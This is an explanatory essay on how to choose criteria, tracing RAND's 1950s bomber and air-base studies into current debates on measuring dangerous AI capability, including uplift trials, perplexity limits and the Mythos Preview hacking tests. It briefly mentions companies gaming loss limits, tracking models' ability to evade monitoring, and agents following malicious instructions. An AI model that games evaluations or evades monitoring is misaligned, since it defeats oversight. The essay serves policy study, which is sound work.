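In January 1951 Armen Alchian, Charles Hitch, Andrew Marshall and three other RAND economists circulated a paper called *What Is the Best System?*, the earliest statement of the criterion problem that Watts knows of. They wrote that a perfect test of which bombing system was best for the country would require a "Social Utility function", a formula giving the total value to society of each possible outcome. They added that nobody had such a function or knew how to derive one.

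They proposed to approximate it by splitting the problem into gains and costs. In symbols, the hope is that utility *U* can be written as

*U* = *G*(*x*) − *C*(*y*)

where *x* stands for things that raise utility, such as enemy targets destroyed, and *y* for things that lower it, such as money spent. An analyst who accepts the split can study bombing effects and costs separately. But this is still suboptimization, because neither half is complete. Choosing what goes into *G* takes political judgment about why the country is fighting. Dollars leave out part of *C*, including the lives lost and the other uses the country had for its steel, fuel and skilled workers. Aircraft that survive a strike do not fit neatly on either side, since they reduce the cost of this strike and increase the damage in the next.

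The economists still thought some tests were better than others. They thought Paxson's ratios of a physical output to a physical input, such as damage per pound of aircraft lost, were likely to select wasteful systems for two reasons. First, returns nearly always diminish, so doubling one input while holding the rest constant seldom keeps doubling the result. Second, other inputs are scarce too, but an analyst who considers only pounds of aircraft lost would accept any amount of extra fuel, training or electronics to save one more pound.

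Daniel Benjamin, who edited Alchian's *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006), recounts that Alchian set out in the late 1940s to correct RAND's engineers on the cost of aircraft but found that they knew something economists had missed. Cost depends on how many aircraft a manufacturer plans to build, as well as on how fast it builds them. A ratio worked out for a small order may therefore not hold for a large one.

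Hitch and Roland McKean put the argument more simply in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). The best system is in principle the one whose value most exceeds its cost, which is close to what Weaver had wanted, but nobody has an agreed way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from destroyed targets. Hitch and McKean listed four common errors in choosing criteria, and McKean extended the list to eight in 1964. The examples below are illustrative, and several are based on R-173.

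| McKean's error | How it could arise in choosing a bomber |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the absolute scale of the objective or cost | Taking the best ratio of damage to losses, however little damage the force does |
| Setting the wrong objective, or the wrong scale of objective | Planning to destroy factories when the aim is to deter an attack |
| Ignoring uncertainty | Choosing for one budget and one kind of war |
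| Ignoring effects on other operations | Giving up jet bombers, and with them experience useful for jet fighters |
| Adopting the wrong concept of cost | Counting aircraft lost but not bases or training |
| Ignoring the time dimension | Treating a bomber ready in two years as equal to one ready in eight |
| Using an "overdetermined" test | Asking for the most damage at the least cost, when the cheapest force is no force |
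| Applying good criteria to the wrong problem | Finding the best bomber for one strike when the war may take several |

### How a ratio can favor the weaker force

McKean compared two bombing systems to show how a ratio of targets destroyed to cost can mislead when it ignores scale. The old system is already on hand, is simple to maintain, and would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion. The new system would destroy 200 targets for $50 billion. The ratio favors the old system, at 10 targets per billion dollars against 4 for the new one. McKean objected that the old system, despite its low cost, might only invite a war and then lose it.

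The ratio leaves out how much the buyer needs and how much he can spend. Fixing either one makes the question well defined, but the answer depends on the level he chooses. The next table assumes that each system comes only in the size McKean described.

| Question | Old system | New system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most targets per $ billion | 10 | 4 | Old |
| Most targets for $1 billion | 10 | Unaffordable | Old |
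| Most targets for $50 billion | 10 | 200 | New |
| Lowest cost of destroying 10 targets | $1 billion | $50 billion | Old |
| Lowest cost of destroying 200 targets | Impossible | $50 billion | New |

Comparing systems by this ratio would work if the old system could grow without limit at the same rate. Fifty billion dollars would then buy fifty copies, which would destroy 500 targets, and destroying 200 targets would cost only $20 billion. In general, if a system always destroys *r* targets per billion dollars, a budget of *B* billion is enough to destroy *rB* targets, and destroying *T* targets costs *T*/*r* billion. The system with the higher *r* is therefore better whether the budget or the number of targets is fixed. Real weapons rarely scale this way. The supply of old bombers is limited, they may reach only the least defended targets, and the enemy adapts to them.

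Comparing bomber systems at a fixed budget or for a fixed objective doesn't determine how large that budget or objective should be. The new system costs $49 billion more than the old one and destroys 190 more targets. Whether those extra targets are worth the money depends on what the country expects to gain by being able to destroy them.

Watts presents McKean's example as a criticism of R-173. The criticism applies to damage per pound and damage per crew, since a tiny force with light losses could score well on both. It applies less to damage per dollar, because Paxson had fixed the budget. The damage-per-dollar test was sound in form but still selected the turboprop. The size of the budget and the limit of one strike undermined the test, so an analyst who had avoided ratios altogether could have made the same recommendation.

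### Does the criterion problem have a general solution?

Watts argues that it has none, though he calls this a conjecture and supports it with cases such as the Allied bombing of Germany. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought the campaign a failure, judging it mainly by how long it took to reduce German war production, which fell only late in the war. The campaign looks more successful by other measures. It drew about a third of Germany's war effort into air defense, and the air battles killed so many experienced pilots that the German air force managed barely 100 sorties over northern France on D-Day, against more than 14,700 by the Allies. None of these measures would help a navy choose the size of a convoy or an air force choose its next bomber.

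Watts admits that he picked his cases, but argues that a few cases needing very different tests are enough to show that no single test suits them all. His argument holds for measures, but it does not rule out a general procedure. In principle, the economists already had one, which was to choose the option whose value exceeds its cost by the most. A president could make it workable by declaring how many dollars he would pay, and how many lives he would risk, to destroy one more target, though those exchange rates would still be his own judgment.

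Watts also compares the problem to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians have proved impossible, but he concedes that nobody is likely to prove anything similar about criteria. The safer claim is that no one has found a general method since 1951, and that such a method would have to settle disagreements about what a country should value, which calculation cannot do.

A criterion can rest on judgment and still be plainly wrong. Some criteria are illogical, such as the most damage at the least cost. Others do not serve the purpose behind them. Wohlstetter observed that one man's means is another man's objective. An engineer may take a radar's scanning angle as his goal, but the radar is part of a fire-control system, which is part of an interceptor, which helps defend a bomber base. He can usually work at one level, provided someone checks whether success there still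 helps at the next. In the bomber study, someone could have asked whether damage in one strike was what the country needed to prevent or win a war.

An analyst can also state where a criterion stops working. In an air-defense analysis, RAND (1951) compared weapons by the number of bombers they would kill for a fixed annual budget. The analysts allowed this comparison between area-defense weapons only if the weapons had the same radius of action, because it counted kills as if the attackers would meet every weapon. A short-range weapon guarding one city kills nothing if the bombers attack another. The measure was as partial as any of Paxson's, but RAND told readers when not to use it. RAND's later air-base study went further, changing its main test as the team learned more about the problem.

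In 1952, after a second very large study, on air defense, RAND's management gave up the search for a mathematical science of war and decided to concentrate on smaller problems where the benefits might be large. The Air Force, meanwhile, had rejected R-173's advice but still took up systems analysis. Watts explains that many officers thought the method's apparent rigor would help them compete with the Navy for money. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that under the conditions of the time such studies could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft. Alchian preferred to develop several alternative weapons and choose among them later. In a passage that Acquisition Talk reprints, he accepted that critics could then show that most of the weapons had been "useless" and had "wasted" millions of dollars.

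## What should count as a dangerous AI capability?

An official who asks which of two AI models is more dangerous must first decide how to measure danger, which is the criterion problem. One model can score higher than the other on a hacking benchmark but give an attacker less help because its safeguards are better. A model that is a year behind its rivals may still be able to shut down a hospital. Officials can choose from at least six measures, each suited to a different decision.

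| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes | Which tasks matter most, and what attackers can do without the model | Which models to test more closely |
| Length of task completed | The longest tasks a model can finish at a given success rate | How harmful the tasks are | How long to let a model work unsupervised |
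| Uplift | How much more people achieve with the model than without it | How many people would try to cause harm | Whether to restrict who can use a model |
| Expected harm | The size of each possible harm times its probability | How people feel about rare disasters | How much to spend on defenses |
| Lead over rivals | The gap between two countries' or companies' models | Whether either model is dangerous | Export controls, research funding, deadlines for repairs |
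| General index | A model's overall ability | Specific dangerous skills, and safeguards | When to slow or review a whole generation of models |

### Scores and task lengths

Benchmarks are quick to run, so an agency can use them to screen dozens of models. But an average score can hide the results that matter most. Suppose two models both score 50 percent on a benchmark of 100 hacking tasks. One solves the 50 easiest, while the other solves 45 of those and the five hardest, which involve taking over a power company's network.

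METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the length of tasks a popular measure with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then estimated the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In a simple version, a model's odds of success on a task that takes a person time *t* are

odds = (*h*/*t*)<sup>*b*</sup>

where *h* is the length at which the model has an even chance, and *b* sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 1. It succeeds 80 percent of the time on two-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. It also succeeds 10 percent of the time on tasks of 72 hours.

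An agency that wants to let this model work on its own network should probably look at the five-minute figure. An official who worries about attackers should look at the 72-hour figure, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. People usually quote the eight-hour figure, which isn't the right measure for either purpose.

### When a ratio picks the weaker model

Attackers have limited budgets, so cost matters too, but dividing successes by dollars can be misleading. In this invented example, model B can solve both tasks that model A can.

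| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks solved, of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Cost per success | $5 | $50 |
| Successes per $100 | 20 | 2 |

A is ten times as dangerous as B when measured by successes per dollar, but B can do six tasks that A cannot do at any price. An attacker with $1,000 could use A to repeat the same two easy attacks 200 times, but he would need B if breaking into a bank's payment system required one of the other six tasks. Comparing A and B only by successes per dollar is the first of McKean's errors, ignoring the absolute scale of the objective.

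The average cost can also make a model look worse because it solved harder tasks. B's eight successes cost $400 in total. If B solved A's two tasks for $5 each, the other six cost an average of $65 each, and B is at least as good as A at every task.

Successes per dollar would be the right measure for some purposes. If B costs $50 even on easy tasks, criminals who want to break into thousands of poorly defended small businesses would choose A, and police who deal with that kind of crime should worry about A. For most other purposes, it would be better to list the tasks each model makes possible and the lowest cost of completing each task.

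### Uplift studies

The best-known uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model, are about biology.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) was an early test of whether language models help people plan such attacks. Small teams played terrorists planning an attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. But the main comparison included only about a dozen teams, so it could have detected only a large effect, and the models dated from 2023.

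In May 2025, Anthropic reported a different result in the system card (a technical report) for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for a task related to acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its usual safeguards, scored 63 percent. Anthropic called this an uplift of about 2.5 times. It could not rule out that the model needed stricter protections, so it applied them as a precaution. The multiple depends a lot on the low starting score. The same gain of 38 percentage points starting from 50 percent would be an uplift of less than 1.8 times.

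Two trials from early 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al.) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

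Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the whole workflow, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

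The two trials used different criteria. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work, which also takes manual skill and practice. Officials worried about novices building something should give more weight to the laboratory trial. Those worried about trained biologists getting expert advice can't learn much from either trial, since both studied novices.

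### What a null result shows

The laboratory trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, but this doesn't rule out uplift. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of about 6. A rise of 6 points would nearly double the success rate of the group without models.

Such trials are very hard to run when successes are rare. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent.

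A null result from a well-run trial makes a large effect unlikely for the people, models, tasks and time limits that the trial covered, which is especially useful to know if a benchmark had suggested a large one. But it can't rule out a small effect, which may matter if thousands of people try. It is also weak evidence about newer models. The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and developers had released much stronger models by the end of 2026. An official with 30 days to decide about a new model will have to rely on older trials and faster tests.

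Positive results also have limits, because someone who writes a better plan or answers more questions correctly may still fail to carry out an attack.

### From uplift to expected harm

To turn uplift into harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people will try and how much damage each success does. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that each succeeds and *D* the average damage, the extra harm from a model is

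extra harm = (*n*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub>) × *D*

with the subscript 1 for a world with the model and 0 for a world without it.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of fraud, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. A new model raises the success rate to 3 percent. That means 20 more successes, or $2 million in extra damage. But if the model also makes the fraud so easy that criminals make 3,000 attempts, there are 80 more successes and $8 million in extra damage. An uplift trial can estimate the success rates but not how many people will try, because the experimenters choose how many take part.

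Expected harm works reasonably well for frequent crimes, since insurers and police have records of them. It works much less well for catastrophes, where nobody has a good estimate of the probability. Even with perfect estimates, ten certain deaths a year and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of 10,000 deaths both come to ten expected deaths a year, but a government might reasonably do more to prevent the second.

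*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces this issue to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Analysts now separate individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Starr suggested limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared to the everyday risks people normally accept.

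Starr also thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. Enthoven said something similar about analysts at the Pentagon. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have also taken over deciding how much risk the public should bear.

Anthropic has lobbied Congress for a law with a harm threshold. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), its draft bill would let the US government block a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or if the model could cause at least $1 billion in property damage. This criterion is better than a benchmark in one way, because people care more about deaths than about test scores. But by the time 50 people are in imminent danger, it may be too late to do much, whereas a test could have revealed the model's ability months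 earlier.

### Absolute and relative risk

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that American policy pays too much attention to how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. A Chinese model that could run a cyberattack by itself would threaten the United States even if an American model were better. Remler thinks relative rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

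Suppose a model needs a score of 50 to attack a water utility. Suppose also that the best American model scores 60 this year and 90 next year, while the best Chinese model scores 30 and then 60. The American lead stays at 30 points, but the Chinese model becomes able to attack the utility.

The gap still matters for some decisions, such as how quickly the utility must use the American model to find and fix its own weaknesses, though the gap is hard to estimate. Uplift is also relative, so a new open-weight model that scores 60 adds little danger if people can already download one just as good.

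Remler seems right that warnings and defenses should depend on what a model can do to actual targets. He recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. His argument is weaker for export controls, because they aim to preserve a lead and officials can't judge them without measuring that lead.

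One of the report's own figures would be more useful in absolute terms. Remler cites a finding that AI agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. That ratio could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 96 percent against 8 percent, and an agency deciding whether to use any of these agents needs the actual rates.

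### Could one number set the limits?

Regulators have already tried a single general measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act used it, as did an order by President Biden that has since been revoked. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that this was reasonable when the EU drafted its law, because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, then took 90 to 99 percent of the computation, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now rely much more on later stages of training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world were still largely based on the assumption that more pretraining would make AI more capable.

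In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring what a model learns in pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should share a measure called perplexity. A tester gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is

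*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)

and the perplexity is e<sup>*L*</sup>. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, so on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki expected more transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." OpenAI's leaders endorsed the measure a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to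 a company that broke it.

Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks, which stop measuring progress once models solve nearly everything in them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It can also reveal a change in the rate of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

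The same figures show that loss can miss large improvements in a model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, almost entirely because of training after the pretraining stage. An official who tracked only the loss would have seen little change.

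Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to the idea of an AI speed limit, gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

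Kaplan's second objection was that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

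Companies also divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 105. If one company's system splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other's into 210, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. A limit of 0.60 would stop only the second. Testers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

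The third drawback is harder to fix. If companies agree to limit only pretraining, they have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki's measure might therefore work well only until companies start training their models around it.

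Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the rule later. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so AI could advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it may seem. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wanted to track a model's loss, its ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This suggests that a sudden fall in loss would justify examining a model more closely, though a high loss would be weak evidence that it is safe. Patel (2026) notes that two models with nearly the same loss may perform very differently on a particular task.

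### Thresholds and a common hazard scale

Whichever measure a government uses, it also has to decide at what level to act. For Starr, a risk threshold was the level of risk above which someone must act. A capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold by assuming that the risk becomes unacceptable at some level of measured ability. But the same measured ability doesn't always carry the same risk. If every hospital repairs a certain weakness, a model that can exploit it becomes less dangerous without any change in its score.

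Chance also affects which models cross a threshold. Suppose a government acts when a model succeeds in at least 10 of 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent has about a 13 percent chance of succeeding fewer than 10 times. A cautious government would set the threshold below the level that worries it or run more attempts.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order has the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

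*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, would replace a single threshold with a public scale of hazard levels. Within six months, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs.

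The Energy Department classifies a nuclear facility by how far the harm could reach if its safeguards failed: only nearby, across the site, or beyond it. Applying this approach to AI would mean testing a model with its safeguards off and then deciding which safeguards it needs. That would separate how dangerous a model could be from how well its developer has protected it, which people often confuse.

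An inspector can measure how much radioactive material a building holds, and physicists can estimate the dose if it escapes, but nobody can yet calculate from a benchmark score how much damage an AI model could do. Biosafety levels are probably the better comparison, since experts assign them partly by judgment, considering how serious a disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists.

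The agencies would also need a rule for combining the three kinds of danger. If they averaged the three levels, a model that was excellent at helping to design weapons but poor at hacking could end up in the middle of the scale. Using the highest level would avoid this but would put more models under strict rules.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill in December that would go further. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. The choice of criterion matters more under a ban, because a small difference between two models could make only one of them illegal.

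Any such scale would also need regular revision. Moonshot released the successor to Kimi K3 about three months after the original, and the November proposal allows twice that long for writing the levels. Levels that refer to particular benchmarks could be out of date by the time they are published. Describing what a model would let someone do, such as "a novice could take over a small company's network", would make the levels last longer, though officials would need new tests to decide which models met them.

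## How did the air-base study change the question it was given?

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to build overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, nearly declined the task because he found it so tedious. Over the next three years he and his colleagues changed the question to how to base the bombers so that enough would survive a surprise attack to strike back. The Air Force, which had rejected the earlier bomber study, accepted their main recommendation.

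### From building sites to distances

According to Watts, the original request concerned matters such as terrain and climate. Congress had authorized $1.5 billion for overseas bomber bases in fiscal year 1952 alone. The Air Force had made its plans when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs, but Wohlstetter realized that as the Soviet stockpile grew, bombers parked near Soviet territory would become easy to destroy, however good the building site. RAND's managers were reluctant to staff another large study, so he persuaded an engineer, Robert Lutz, and two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, to join him.

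Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, separated two kinds of cost. Locality costs depend on the site itself, such as its weather and the local supply of builders. Building a base in the Arctic, for example, could cost five times as much as building one elsewhere. Location costs depend on where the base lies in relation to everything else. The Air Force had asked mainly about locality, but the team concentrated on location, which they described with four distances:

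- from the base to the targets
- from the base to the best points for entering Soviet air defenses
- from the base to its source of supplies
- from the base to the places from which Soviet forces could attack it

These distances pull in different directions. A base close to its targets is usually also close to Soviet bombers.

The team took the aircraft as given. The Air Force planned to have about 1,600 B-47s by 1956, including the reconnaissance version. A B-47 could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling, but even the closest bases in the United States were about 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most B-47s in the United States in peacetime and move them overseas when war began. The team compared a better-defended version of this plan with three alternatives.

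| Wartime bases | How the bombers reach their targets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases, near the Soviet Union | Short flights, with a few tankers | Soviet bombers can easily reach the parked aircraft |
| Intermediate overseas bases, farther back | Longer flights, with more tankers | Parked aircraft are still exposed to atomic attack, and tankers are expensive |
| United States | Refueling in the air | Tankers take most of the budget |
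| United States | Refueling on the ground at overseas staging bases | Bombers are exposed for a few hours when they stop |

### What extra range costs

Each extra tanker adds less range than the one before, so the cost of refueling in the air rises much faster than the distance. The table gives the team's estimates for B-47s. The last column applies them to a hypothetical budget that would buy 1,000 bombers at the shortest radius.

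| Combat radius (nautical miles) | Distance, relative to 1,750 | Cost, relative to 1,750 | Bombers for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | 1.0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3,600 | 2.1 | 3 | 333 |
| 4,200 | 2.4 | 5 | 200 |
| 5,200 | 3.0 | 10 | 100 |

The real costs would have been higher, because these figures leave out bombers that turn back or crash when a rendezvous with a tanker goes wrong. Building a bigger bomber would not have solved the problem, because a B-47 with intercontinental range would have been enormous, expensive and easier to shoot down.

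Refueling on the ground was much cheaper than refueling in the air. A staging base with fast fuel pumps added roughly 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, not counting the cost of defending the base. The team calculated the cost of destroying 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets in a summer campaign. The force that refueled in the air cost 3.2 times as much as the one that refueled on the ground, although both used the same bombers and the same American bases.

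Staging bases also gave the bombers better routes. The short routes from America approached the Soviet Union from the north, where summer nights are brief, and Soviet commanders could have massed their fighters there. With staging bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, bombers could also attack from the south in darkness, and the defenders would have had to spread out.

### How survival became the test

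The team found that bombers were in danger even in the United States. If the Soviet Union aimed 120 atomic bombs at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, it could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on American bases. If crews had enough warning to fly the bombers away, the loss would be under 20 percent. Wohlstetter and his colleagues therefore recommended more radar, keeping skeleton crews on some bases at all times, and letting a radar warning trigger evacuation automatically.

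Evacuation would not work for most overseas bases because the warning would come too late. At a staging base, though, a B-47 could land, refuel, change crews, and leave within two or three hours. The team proposed having more of these bases than the traffic required and using them irregularly, with feints and dummy B-47s, so that Soviet planners would not know which ones were occupied.

The analysts preferred getting aircraft off the bases before an attack to sheltering or dispersing them, because of how the Soviet Union could respond. It could use twice as many bombs against twice as many operating bases, and larger bombs against stronger shelters. But a larger bomb would not help it destroy aircraft that had already left.

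The final comparison included two levels of Soviet attack. When the Soviet Union committed 30 bombs and 200 aircraft, the force on advanced overseas bases cost more than one of the two American-based forces and less than the other. When it committed 120 bombs and 400 aircraft, the advanced-base force cost as much as the American-based force that depended on tankers, while the cost of the ground-refueled force hardly changed. The intermediate bases did worst of all because they needed many more tankers than the advanced bases but were about as vulnerable to atomic attack.

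The printed report ranks the systems by the cost of destroying a fixed set of targets, and then by the number of targets destroyed for a fixed budget. Survival is not its formal test, but it counts bombers destroyed on the ground as a cost, which can reverse a judgment. In one calculation, better defenses for the overseas bases raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 percent but lowered the cost per surviving bomber by 35 percent. An analyst who counted bombers bought would therefore have rejected defenses that were worth paying for when counting survivors. For both figures to be right, the defenses must have doubled the share of bombers that survived (1.30 / 0.65 = 2).

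Andrew Marshall, who had commented on a draft of the study, told Watts in 2016 that survival had eventually become Wohlstetter's main test. Marshall was recalling events from more than sixty years earlier, but the report supports his account. It describes deterring a war as a separate purpose from winning one, and it notes that the position of American forces at Pearl Harbor had invited an attack. A force that an enemy can destroy on the ground may also invite attack.

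### How much did the study change?

The team gave the Air Force about 92 briefings during the study. After a group of Air Force staff reviewed the study, the service adopted its main recommendation, to fly from American bases and refuel on the ground overseas. Watts reports that Edward Quade later credited the study with saving $1 billion in planned overseas construction. Quade had advised the team on its methods, so he was not a neutral judge. His figure also covers only construction and leaves out the new spending on radar and defenses that the study recommended.

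The Air Force was already moving in the same direction. Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that its heavy bombers were due to operate much as they recommended, that SAC had an evacuation plan, and that since early 1954 the Air Force had been planning to fly some medium bombers from the United States too. They attributed these changes to the growing Soviet stockpile. But they had briefed SAC and Air Force headquarters on a nearly complete version of the study in mid-1953, which may have prompted some of the changes. The study probably sped up a shift that the Air Force would eventually have had to make because of Soviet bombs.

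The recommendation also had limits, because most of the calculations used one set of industrial targets. If SAC's main task had been to slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe, overseas operating bases would have looked better, because their crews could have responded faster to a changing front. The team pointed this out and noted that the Air Force could convert staging bases into operating bases if necessary.

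### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Testing an AI model on its own is a little like choosing an air base by its terrain. The results are useful, but the harm a model causes also depends on who attacks, what other tools they have, how quickly defenders repair their systems, and how attackers and defenders react to each other.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its best model for hacking at the time. It gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access". The program had about 50 partners by late May and later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

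In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles. In The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI later used to test Kimi K3, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Nobody was defending the network in these tests or in Kimi K3's.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. On an index that combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

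Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Across 21 organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw. To separate the model's ability from the extra spending, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

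Even a perfect measurement of the model would not settle whether Anthropic was right to restrict it. The table compares the questions that a test of the model can answer with those that require a study of the whole system.

| Subject | Question about the model | Question about the whole system | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Can it find and exploit flaws? | Do users install repairs before attackers exploit the flaws? | How many users have installed each patch |
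| Attackers' alternatives | Does it score higher than other models? | Could attackers do as much with models they already have? | How many of the same flaws other models find for the same money |
| Delay | What can it do now? | How many flaws do defenders close before attackers get an equal model? | What attacks would have followed an immediate release |

### Are defenders patching fast enough?

The best public data on patching cover open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, recorded Anthropic's figures for May 22. Anthropic (2026) published the November figures on its dashboard.

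| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

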